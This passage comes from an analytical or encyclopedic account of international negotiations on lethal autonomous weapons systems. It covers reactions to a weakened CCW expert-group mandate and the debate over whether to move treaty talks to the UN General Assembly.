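Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, and the Swiss foreign ministry called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. They noted that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules, and repeated its call for meaningful human control. Stop Killer Robots criticised the mandate as diluted and said it would delay a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

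The Swiss are right that the group's task has changed. Under its previous mandate, reproduced in United Nations (2025), it was to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument, and now it has to draft the instrument itself. The word "elaborate" does not rule out a treaty either. In 2019 the UN General Assembly, on a Russian initiative, set up a committee to elaborate a convention on cybercrime, which the Assembly adopted five years later. Unlike that committee, the GGE has not been told to write a convention, and now that the words "prohibitions and restrictions" are gone, its mandate does not even commit it to proposing any.

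### Talks outside the CCW

Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. The obvious place is the General Assembly, where a majority can act without consensus. It adopted the resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, and informal consultations followed in New York in 2025. The margin overstates support for a treaty, because a government can vote for consultations without accepting any particular rule.

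The strongest calls to move the talks out of the CCW have come from campaigners and commentators, while many governments still want to keep them there. Britain told the preparatory meeting that the convention was "uniquely suited" to the subject. Russia called discussion in other forums counterproductive, so it would be unlikely to join a treaty negotiated there.
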